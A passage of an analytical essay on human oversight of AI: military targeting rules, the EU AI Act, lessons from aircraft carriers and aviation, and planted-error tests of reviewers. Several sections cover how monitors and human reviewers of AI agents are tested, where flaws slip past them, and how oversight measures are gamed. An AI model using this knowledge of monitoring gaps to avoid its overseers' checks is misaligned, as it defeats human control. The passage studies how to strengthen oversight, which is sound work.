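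Even a modest revision could matter, because some officials believe the directive is stricter than it is. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that Pentagon policy required a human to authorise an engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong". Five years later, a defence official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text doesn't require this. Officers who think it does will presumably insist on a person's approval, so merely clarifying the text could lower the working standard without removing any legal duty.

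### What Congress might add

A defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a statutory requirement. According to Liang (2026), *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill would also require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if it failed. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

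Records of near misses could be the most useful of these additions because they would reveal some weaknesses before anyone died, though they would not include errors that nobody noticed. The committee made the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring reliability, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Another provision would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects the retention of essential fighting skills, which might help show whether officers can still judge targets without the software.

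The bill also calls for commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) credits the measure to Arizona senator Mark Kelly. Responsibility gives commanders a reason to check carefully, but not the time and information they need to do so. The military can hold a commander responsible for a strike even if the commander had only 22 seconds to consider the target.

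The House committee's version leaves more of the detail to the Pentagon, but it is broader in one respect. It would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That could bring the building of target lists under the directive for the first time. Combined with the Senate's requirements for records, this extension would correct current practice more than either draft would alone. Both texts were still committee drafts in the summer, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's rules would finally pass.

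Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the last revision, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the next one because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress could usefully put the central role of human decisions into law. These positions are compatible because commanders have good reason to reject a weapon that misses or attacks their own side, but less reason to slow down a targeting process that seems to be working.

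### A supplier asks for a firmer limit

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and its $200 million contract was cancelled, CBS News reported.

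A contract that allows any lawful use adds no standard of its own. The law of war doesn't expressly require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon interprets the word "appropriate" in its own directive. Anthropic's terms would have set a firmer limit by private agreement. Google accepted a contract for "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters report summarised by Fudan University. The contract contains wording about human supervision but gives Google no veto, so the Pentagon would largely decide in practice what that wording requires.

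The government's position also has some merit. A supplier that could alter or withdraw a model during a war might disrupt an operation, and voters did not elect its managers to make military policy. The June memorandum adopted this view. Under it, agencies are to use contracts to prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, and to terminate contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026). But concern about sudden interference does not justify rejecting every limit on use. The Pentagon could agree in advance to a human check before each attack and still forbid the supplier to interfere with the system afterwards.

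Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's response. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal court in California ruled one designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November. These cases are about procurement and free speech, so they don't settle how much human control a weapon needs, but for now the government has rejected a supplier's attempt to harden the standard.

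### Rules that are still being written

Governments may soon have to define human control more precisely. At a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), but governments have not decided whether the text will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

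The decision neither approves nor corrects existing practice. As in earlier debates, the drafters could exclude current air defences or praise them without examining them. Or they could ask states to disclose how much time and information operators have, which would also give later interpreters a public practice to judge.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's binding rules on human oversight. Article 14 was due to apply in August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and a year later to AI in regulated products. The dates are now 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delay also affects Article 26, which requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so a person refused credit by software can already challenge a token human review.

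The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. The European Commission had asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish them by April 2025. One of the standards covers logging, transparency and human oversight. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted special measures to speed up the main standards, which they hoped to have available by the end of 2026. Following the standards will be voluntary, but once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

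This gives the committees that write the standards considerable influence over what "effective" oversight means. Their members include people from companies that sell AI, who know what is technically possible but also benefit from rules their products already meet. The Act requires providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A committee could read this as a reason to copy the review screens and workloads that companies use now. It could also require providers to test whether reviewers catch planted errors, since researchers have already run such tests on radiologists and programmers. Meanwhile, organisations that use AI will keep developing their own review habits, and by December 2027 many may regard those habits as the state of the art.

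## When does experience make oversight stricter?

The habits that organisations form while they wait for the AI Act can be strict. In some dangerous jobs people have checked each other's work strictly for decades, and in a few they have become stricter with experience. In the mid-1980s the Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts set out to explain how, and the psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. As Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, they chose organisations that could easily have had disasters but hadn't: the US Navy's aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and a Californian nuclear power plant. They came to call these high-reliability organisations.

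Weick and his colleagues later named five habits that such organisations share. Their members dwell on failures, distrust simple explanations, watch everyday operations closely, prepare to recover from errors, and in an emergency let the person who knows most decide, regardless of rank.

### A million settings on a carrier deck

A jet landing on a carrier hooks one of four cables stretched across the deck, each connected to a machine below deck, called an arresting engine, that brings the jet to a stop. Because the jet may catch any of the cables, crews set all four engines by hand for its weight. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can pull out the jet's tailhook, and if it is too light, the jet can roll off the deck into the sea. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe as many as a dozen people around the ship who listen while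 others repeat the settings and are ready to react to anything that doesn't fit the routine.

By April 1987 the USS Enterprise had made 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. By the rule of three, the rate of such losses was therefore no more than about three in a million settings, a much tighter limit than 24 shuttle flights could give. But crews didn't record wrong settings that somebody corrected in time, so nobody could tell how often the first setting was wrong, or whether the listeners were catching a larger or smaller share of mistakes than they used to.

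Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must suspend flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior first. Officers may later criticise the sailor's judgment, but they don't penalise a mistaken stop and often publicly congratulate a correct one. In the imaginary claims office with its thirty-second quota, by contrast, a doctor who takes longer to check a claim carefully has to explain why.

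Almost the whole crew of the carrier changes every forty months or so, and Rochlin and colleagues concluded that this turnover helps to preserve the standard. Long-serving petty officers have to keep teaching the job, new officers keep questioning how people do it, and nobody has time to settle into the comfortable routine that the researchers regarded as a great enemy of reliability. A newcomer to an office that reviews AI output may instead speed up to match everyone else. The carrier probably avoids this because its newcomers are taught by people whose job is to pass on the strict standard.

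The Navy could still weaken the standard from outside. To save money, it cut one carrier's training before deployment by two weeks, and the crew had to finish training in the middle of a demanding exercise. The risks rose visibly. Officers and crew were openly unhappy with their performance, which suggests that they still held themselves to the older standard. The referees, however, made their evaluation easier to compensate. If they did that every year, the easier evaluation could become normal.

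Over the longer run, carrier flying has become much safer. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* gives US Navy figures of 776 naval aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. Part of this 99 per cent fall is due to the Navy having far fewer aircraft by 2015, and part to angled decks and better landing aids.

A strict habit can also outlive its purpose. Roberts retells a story, probably apocryphal, about an American artillery crew on the eve of the Second World War. Whenever the gun fired, one man stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody knew why until a veteran of the previous war explained that the stance was for holding the horses, which the crew no longer used.

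### Accidents that care cannot prevent

The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less hopeful. After the Three Mile Island accident, he argued that interactive complexity and tight coupling make some systems prone to disaster. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines both terms. In a system with interactive complexity, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part rapidly affects many others. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) explains that a "normal accident" happens when everyone tries hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and set off a cascade.

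The idea of a normal accident doesn't excuse carelessness. Perrow didn't count Chernobyl or Fukushima as normal accidents, because he blamed their managers. He proposed dividing complex systems into modules so that a failure in one can't spread, and abandoning systems that are too dangerous and can't be divided.

Perrow also doubted that extra checks make such systems safer, because backups add complexity and encourage people to take risks. Challenger had two O-rings in each joint. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that the second ring made managers confident the shuttle would survive a cold launch even if the first ring failed, but when the first failed, it led the second to fail too. The standby step that commanders added to Patriot after the Tornado incident had a similar flaw. An organisation that adds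 a second human reviewer should ask whether the two will see different evidence, and whether each will relax because the other is there.

It is hard to say which theory is right. Leveson and colleagues complain that a plane crash seems to support Perrow and a decline in crashes his opponents. The theories also partly answer different questions, since Rochlin could be right that people can keep strict habits even if Perrow is right that such habits don't prevent every accident.

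The most damaging criticism concerns the choice of cases. The Berkeley researchers watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay flying in bad weather without serious consequences. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. Carrier crews and controllers both worked with technology that had changed slowly and that they understood well. The researchers also studied only successes, so they risked the reverse of the mistake accident investigators make when they study only failures. Roberts concedes that most research in the field still relies on cases chosen this way, and that "high reliability" has become a marketing label. Dulac and colleagues add that landing on carriers has a higher accident rate than many other high-risk activities.

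These objections limit how widely the lessons apply, but they don't refute the observation that daily work can sustain strict checking. A more serious gap here is that the researchers knew little about how these organisations had worked in the past, so they could not show that experience had made the checking stricter. Changes in civil aviation are better documented.

### Air France 447 and flying by hand

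Airline pilots spend most of a flight supervising automation, and they have to take over when it fails. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the co-pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost their lift. The crew never recognised this stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

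French investigators reported in 2012 that neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. Other crews had already lost their speed readings on the same types of aircraft and landed safely, and Air France had decided to replace the faulty probes. Aviation's reporting of near misses had worked, but too slowly, and the first new probes reached the airline only six days before the accident.

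In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned airlines that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA thought that continuous use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly, and encouraged more flying by hand. The European regulator, EASA, gave a similar warning. It found that some airlines encouraged pilots to switch automation off whenever possible below a certain height, while others told them to use full automation at all times except take-off and landing, so pilots at those airlines could lose practice by following company policy.

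The regulators then tried to change what counted as normal. The FAA issued a training rule in 2013 but gave airlines until 2019 to comply. It also asked airlines to include manual flying in their operating policies, training and proficiency checks. In 2022 it published *Flightpath Management*, which gives broader advice on how pilots should monitor automation and fly without it. These steps raised the official standard, though much of it is still guidance.

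There is little evidence that pilots became better. By early 2016 the FAA had not evaluated whether pilots were flying by hand more often. *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (Werfelman, 2022) reports that in February 2022 the agency cited persistent "vulnerabilities" in how crews managed automation. A regional safety group's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024) cites a survey by the airlines' trade association in which a significant number of pilots said their manual skills had declined. Pilots' own reports are weak evidence of skill, but these do not suggest that the problem was solved.

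The advice may also have concentrated on the wrong skill. NASA researchers tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found in 2014 that their manual skills had stayed fairly reliable, but their thinking skills had declined more. The FAA's safety team summarised the result in a paper, writing that skills such as navigation and recognising failures "erode quickly if not practiced". The Air France crew needed to work out what was happening at least as much as they needed to handle the controls. Reviewers of AI output might likewise gain little from doing the whole task by hand once a month if they never practise spotting the machine's mistakes.

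### Observers on ordinary flights

Airlines have had more success at finding out how crews actually work. In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit on a normal flight and records the difficulties the crew meets, the errors they make and how they deal with both. The airline promises not to use the notes against anyone, and pilots can refuse to take part. The audit comes closer to showing whether pilots follow the procedures on routine flights, while a conventional check flight, which a pilot can fail, mainly shows whether the pilot is able to follow them.

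Robert Helmreich, a psychologist who helped develop the method, reported in the medical journal *BMJ* in 2000 that deliberate rule-breaking made up 54 per cent of the errors observers had recorded, and that only 2 per cent of those violations had consequences. At that rate, a pilot who skipped a step would see nothing go wrong 49 times out of 50. According to theories of drift, this is how shortcuts survive. The audit reveals them without an accident having to happen first.

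Continental Airlines audited its flights with observers aboard in 1996, trained its pilots in managing errors, and repeated the audit in 2000. It reported 70 per cent fewer approaches that failed its criteria for a stable descent, along with better use of checklists. Pilots probably behave better when observed, but observers were aboard for both audits, so their presence alone doesn't explain the improvement. However, there was no comparison airline, and Continental made other changes in those years, so the result is good evidence that practice became stricter but weaker evidence that the audit was the reason.

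An audit may also show that the rule needs changing. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a report by an aviation working group, recommended revising procedures based on operating experience and studying when and why crews don't follow them.

### What makes practice tighten

The cases suggest five conditions under which experience makes oversight stricter. These conditions are hypotheses, because the cases come from a handful of organisations, several of which researchers chose for their success.

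Experience makes oversight stricter only when failures are visible and somebody can quickly trace them to what people did. A bad landing on an aircraft carrier is obvious within seconds. After Air France 447 crashed, searchers took almost two years to recover its recorders from the seabed, and until then nobody could know how the crew had reacted.

When an organisation can't see its own errors, the people it harms can point them out, as YouTube users did through appeals in 2020. Passengers can't judge what happens in a cockpit, but the pilots face the same danger in a crash, which may partly make up for this. An officer who approves targets or a doctor who refuses claims doesn't share the risk in this way.

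People must also be able to admit mistakes safely. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. A United Airlines crew had nearly done the same six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA can usually avoid an FAA penalty.

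Another condition is that someone who doesn't have to answer for lost output can stop the work. The sailor on the carrier deck is part of the operation, so protection from blame matters more there than a separate job title. Stopping must also be reasonably safe. When the deck crew waves off a pilot, the pilot can circle over an empty sea, but Leveson and colleagues describe pilots at busy airports who broke off a landing and came too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. Postponing a strike on a building is usually safe, but holding fire when a missile may be seconds away can be dangerous.

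Finally, colleagues have to criticise shortcuts. Peer criticism alone makes any standard firmer, including a bad one, because a group can just as easily criticise someone for being slow. It tends to make oversight stricter only if the group can see the harm shortcuts cause.

After the 2003 incidents, Patriot met at least two of these conditions, since the failures were unmistakable and the Air Force could take away the crews' authority to fire. The four newer uses of AI meet them unevenly:

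| | Targeting | Moderation | Clinics | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures visible and traced | Seldom, and findings often stay secret | Wrong removals more than missed violations | Often, but sometimes years later | Bugs quickly, security flaws less so |
| Those harmed can complain | Rarely with any effect | Yes, especially in the EU | Yes, if they learn of the error | Yes, if the user is the one harmed |
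| Protected reporting | Little public evidence | Little public evidence | Partly, through confidential incident schemes | No common scheme |
| Someone independent can stop work | Doubtful after cuts to civilian-protection staff | Regulators can act, but slowly | In trials more than in daily use | An automated reviewer can block single actions |
| Peers criticise shortcuts | Unknown | Some moderators do | Some doctors do | For code, but less for commands |

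Users of AI coding tools approve nearly every command, even though conditions in coding seem to favour stricter oversight. This is probably because the failures they see are mostly bugs, while approval prompts are meant to stop rarer events, such as a deleted database. A condition helps make oversight stricter only if it holds for the errors that the check is meant to catch. Similarly, in content moderation, a user whose post disappears has a strong reason to complain, but someone harmed by a post that stayed up may never learn that the platform reviewed it. Complaints could therefore push a platform to remove less without making its reviewers more careful.

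Targeting does worst. Secrecy hides the errors, the victims have little influence, and a commander who delays a strike may have to explain why.

### Building a military norm from below

Researchers who had argued that military practice was eroding human control have since tried to use practice to strengthen it. Ingvild Bode led their project, AutoPractices, with funding from the European Research Council. According to CORDIS, the EU's research portal, the reasoning was that if practices make norms, the people involved could "shape a positive norm of human control" by changing what they do.

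In September 2025 the project published a map of practices, *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025, prepared with Bode). It draws on open-ended surveys, interviews and two workshops. By July 2025 the project involved 47 soldiers, lawyers, engineers, academics and campaigners, all speaking for themselves and not for their employers. The map groups their suggestions under eight themes and links them to stages in a system's life, from the decision to build it to its retirement.

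Many of the suggestions are more specific than the phrase "meaningful human control". One is that designers should give operators other sources for checking the system's output. Another is that commanders should limit the speed of operations so that people have time to intervene, except when defending against something like an incoming missile, and should show what one participant called "tactical patience". For armies, the suggestions are to set a period after which a system needs new testing, and to sign contracts that let them demand changes at no extra cost if a system's changing behaviour reduces human control. A further suggestion is that nobody should reduce the human role to a veto or "nominal approval".

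Several suggestions match the conditions under which experience makes oversight stricter. Participants wanted independent testing and a culture in which people report errors "without restraint", and they named civil aviation's standards as one model to consider. The AutoPractices Project's follow-up, *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), proposes recording what happens during use, as an aircraft's black box does, and having several operators review a targeting decision. It also recommends that planners consider in advance whether routine use of a system will weaken human skills.

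Two of the map's aims could conflict. Participants wanted records that trace decisions to particular people, so that somebody is accountable, but operators who expect investigators to use those records against them will be slower to report mistakes. The map warns against extensive surveillance but doesn't explain how to reconcile the two. Aviation addressed the problem by having an agency other than the regulator collect the reports. Armies would find that harder when the mistake may be a war crime, which no reporting scheme should excuse.

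The label "bottom-up" also seems odd for this process because, by Bode's own distinction, experts who discuss good conduct in workshops are making a deliberative norm, not a procedural one. The carrier crews, by contrast, learned much of the job at sea and wrote little of it down. The map is closer to the work of a norm entrepreneur, and will become a practice only if armies train people in it and operators repeat it. According to the project, defence organisations already follow many of these practices with other systems, which should make them easier to adopt. Bode (2026) presented the recommendations on documentation and feedback at an informal UN exchange in June, but presenting them to diplomats does not by itself change how any targeting cell works.

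To test whether the map works, an army could introduce the map's practices in some targeting cells first and in similar cells a year later, choosing the order at random so that the keenest units don't all go first. It would plant known errors in exercises before and after the change. Suppose cells using the new practices caught 70 of 100 planted errors and the others caught 50 of 100. The margin of error on that difference would be about 13 percentage points either way, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. With only 25 errors in each group, the margin would be about 27 points, too wide to rule out chance.

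The army would need to repeat the test at wartime speed, since "tactical patience" is easy with ten targets a day. It would also need to repeat the test after the trainers have left, because Rasmussen expected the effect of safety campaigns to end with the campaigns. More reports of mistakes in the first year wouldn't be a bad sign if the catch rate held steady, as operators may only be admitting errors they used to hide. To learn whether the practices had become a norm, observers would also have to see how a cell treats an officer who delays a strike to check a building and whose concern proves unfounded.

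## How can justified relaxation be told from erosion?

If an AI system has become more accurate, a team may be right to check its outputs less, because checking every one as before may take time that harder cases need. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists did 44 per cent less reading with no sign that they missed more cancers. But a team may also check less because its members have got used to the system and stopped looking. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the two teams apart, since both spend less time on each case, approve almost everything and have had no recent disaster. Both would probably also explain the change by saying that the system is reliable.

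### Why approval rates can't settle it

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 10 of them dangerous. A careful reviewer rejects all 10, plus 20 harmless ones. A careless reviewer rejects 30 at random. Both approve 97 per cent, but the careless reviewer catches only 0.3 dangerous outputs on average and has about a 74 per cent chance of catching none. A perfect reviewer would reject only the 10 dangerous outputs and approve 99 per cent, so a manager who took a high approval rate as a sign of carelessness would suspect the perfect reviewer more than either of the others.

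A quota for rejections would make this worse. If the manager required everyone to reject 5 per cent, the perfect reviewer would have to reject 40 harmless outputs, and the careless one could comply by rejecting 20 more at random.

Approval rates are useful mainly when they are at or near 100 per cent. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write and test, an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. That inference is sound over a long period but not over a short one. If 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, even a perfect reviewer has a 37 per cent chance of finding nothing to reject in a batch of 100.

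The catch rate distinguishes careful reviewers from careless ones, but calculating it requires knowing which outputs were dangerous. Nobody knows this in everyday work, so an organisation has to plant some dangerous outputs itself.

### Fictional bombs at the airport

Airports have tested screeners with planted threats for years, because real bombs are so rare that most screeners will never see one. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software had planted it. The software records every hit and miss. At many airports, under EU rules, screeners who miss too many planted images must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

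*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the scores measure a relevant skill. But screeners found only 79 per cent of the items in the covert tests, a smaller share than of the planted images, so a screener who scores 90 per cent on planted images would not necessarily find 90 per cent of real bombs.

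One likely reason is that some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 such images and judged that 34 per cent had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners can learn to look for these signs instead of weapons. They can also come to recognise images they have seen before. Scores at Buser's airport rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images.

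A team that reviews AI output could reduce this problem by planting errors that the system has actually made, with the details changed. It would also need to plant several kinds of error. People tend to miss things that rarely appear, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted cases help. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only a tenth of the real trials contained a T. They found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in extra trials with a known target and told them afterwards where it was. But when there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. A hospital that planted only wrong doses might therefore make its staff better at noticing wrong doses but no better at noticing that an allergy warning was missing. Their score on the planted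 errors would then overstate how well they caught other kinds.

Planting cases is also useless if nobody collects the results. Grover (2016), a director at GAO, told the US Senate in *Aviation Security* that some American airports had failed to report planted-image results to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) between 2009 and 2014. GAO attributed the gaps to incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploads. The TSA also ran covert tests, but an independent contractor's results indicated that these had probably overstated the screeners' performance.

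AI companies could test their oversight by planting flaws in the work of their own AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for the people who oversee agents doing AI research, and says nobody has yet published such a test of the human reviewers who work behind automated monitors. (Anthropic's planted-command study tested people in the role of ordinary users.) The paper proposes planting flaws among everything the agents do and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. Planting them only in the reviewers' queue could be very misleading. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and after further automated filtering people read about 50. Those readers could catch every planted flaw in their queue even if most dangerous actions never reached them.

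### How many planted cases are enough?

A small test can easily miss a moderate decline. If the catch rate falls from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of planted cases needed in each period is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 7.85 applies when the organisation accepts a 5 per cent risk of seeing a change when there is none and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (80 per cent power). For a fall from 90 to 80 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 200 planted cases before the change and 200 after it. With only 50 in each period, the chance of detecting the fall would be less than 30 per cent. Detecting a fall from 90 to 50 per cent would take about 20 cases per period, and detecting a fall from 90 to 85 per cent would take nearly 700.

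A team that reviews 100 outputs a day and plants three more would need about 67 working days to collect 200 results, so it could check itself roughly once a quarter. Those results would measure only the team as a whole. Buser and colleagues found that even a rough comparison of individual screeners required about 100 planted images per person, and that scores with consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, required 214 on average.

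Relaxing the check may have been justified even if the catch rate has clearly fallen. If the system now makes a tenth as many dangerous errors, reviewers who catch half of them let fewer through than they did when they caught 90 per cent.

An organisation therefore also needs to know how often the system is wrong, which it can't learn from planted cases. Experts would have to examine a random sample of real outputs thoroughly. By the rule of three, they would need 3,000 outputs without a dangerous error to be 95 per cent confident that the rate of such errors is no higher than one in 1,000. They would have to start again after any update that might change the rate.

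### Cheaper evidence and how people game it

Review time is the easiest thing to measure. A very short time can prove that a review was inadequate, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a long time is much weaker evidence that a review was careful. A reviewer can open a case and then answer emails, and a compulsory delay may only make people wait. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which forcing people to pause before they answered did not stop them from missing rare targets more often.

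Disagreement logs record when a reviewer departs from the AI's recommendation and why. If only disagreement needs a written reason, agreeing is less work, so reviewers have a reason to approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reasons for agreement too, and auditing a sample of agreements. It also recommends that reviewers form their own judgment before they see the AI's. If they record that judgment, a manager can see how often they changed it after seeing the AI's. But reviewers under pressure can paste in a stock reason, or enter any first answer and then adopt the AI's.

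In a blind second review, another person examines the same outputs without knowing what the AI recommended or what the first reviewer decided. Comparing the two reviews can give an estimate of how many errors both people missed. Suppose Anna finds eight errors, Ben finds six, and four of them are the same. Ben found half of the errors Anna found, so if they worked independently, he probably found about half of all the errors, which would make 12 in total. Between them they found 10, so about two remain. The estimate will be too low if both tend to miss the same difficult errors. Colleagues can also protect each other by being lenient on doubtful cases. A manager can choose easy cases for the sample, so someone outside the team should choose the cases at random.

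An observer can notice things that logs don't record, such as whether a reviewer opens the evidence or asks a colleague. Little research does this, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or uses artificial tasks. People may work more carefully when watched. In another experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, filming people improved their detection overall, though they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Observation is therefore better for learning how people review than for measuring how many errors they usually catch.

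Planted tests can be gamed as well. A reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error, so the test must also include outputs known to be good. A reviewer may also notice an error but lack the power to stop it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) therefore suggests checking afterwards whether reviewers could change outcomes. A manager could trace 50 rejected outputs and count how many were used anyway.

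### What if people can't do the job?

Good measurements might show that a human check never worked. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies and policy documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, others emphasise human discretion, and the strictest call for "meaningful" oversight. Green argued that they all assume people can correct an algorithm's mistakes, while most research suggests that people can't do so reliably. People often override good advice and follow bad advice, and explaining how an algorithm reached its answer can make them trust wrong answers more.

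Staff miss an algorithm's errors partly because the task is hard. An agency typically adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to notice when its predictions are wrong. Green thinks this is harder than making the prediction unaided.

Green's more original argument is that ineffective oversight can do harm by making a bad system acceptable. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld the sentence in the case before it because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green saw the court's position as contradictory, because a score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and the court's doubts about its accuracy and fairness matter if it does.

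Oversight also gives an organisation's leaders someone to blame. After a false facial recognition match led to a man's wrongful arrest, Detroit's police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green argued that the chief and the suppliers, who had chosen to put such a system into use, were more responsible than the officers who relied on it.

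If Green is right, an agency that relaxes a useless check may lose little safety, and one that keeps it may go on reassuring the public without good reason. He would put the burden of proof on the agency rather than let algorithms run alone. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits them and show by experiment that people can oversee it as planned. The experiments would start with lay people and move on to the professionals who would use the system. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report, and the agency would have to monitor how its staff used the algorithm afterwards.

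*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues, more hopefully, that oversight can be effective if overseers have the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, self-control and intentions that fit the role. When one of these is missing, many failures of review are weaker evidence of a human limit. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the power to hold fire but very little information. But listing the conditions doesn't show an organisation that its own reviewers meet them, so Green's demand for evidence still applies. Green calls it an open question how much oversight could improve, and mentions promising results from asking people to decide before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

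A stronger objection to his proposal is that institutional review can also become nominal. Councillors with a long technical report and one evening to discuss it are in much the same position as NASA's top reviewers. Public approval would at least make clear who was responsible for adopting the system, but would not guarantee that anyone had examined the evidence.

### Single cases and whole systems

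*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes oversight of single cases from oversight of the system. In "real-time" oversight, a person corrects or stops individual outputs, as when a radiologist changes an AI-written report. In "systemic" oversight, people look for patterns across many outputs and can retrain the AI or reorganise the work around it. For example, a hospital committee might restrict the AI to certain groups of patients. The framework also includes a "compliance" layer for enforcing laws and contracts.

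This separation helps because a reviewer who sees one case at a time can rarely judge whether it is safe to check less. A team can work for months without a visible failure whether it catches 90 per cent of errors or half. At the failure rates in the earlier example of a team that reviews 100 outputs a day, 50 such teams could expect a combined total of about five failures in 100 days at the higher catch rate and 25 at the lower one. People who can see the combined results should therefore decide whether to relax a check.

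However, system-level oversight can't simply replace the reading of individual cases, because it relies partly on reviewers who notice something odd and report it. If people read half as many of a hospital's scans, the hospital will probably receive fewer such reports even if the AI is no better than before. It would need to examine a larger random sample of scans to make up for the lost information.

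Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, writing down who did what showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The framework exposes such gaps well, but it sets no minimum catch rate or review time, and Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that it is still difficult to test whether oversight meets legal requirements.

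### A test for relaxing a check

A reduction in checking is justified if someone accountable decided on it, using evidence gathered beforehand, with a stated limit and a way back. An auditor could look for the following:

| Question | Signs of a justified relaxation | Signs of erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | A named person with the power to refuse, who answers for the result | Nobody can say when or why the change happened |
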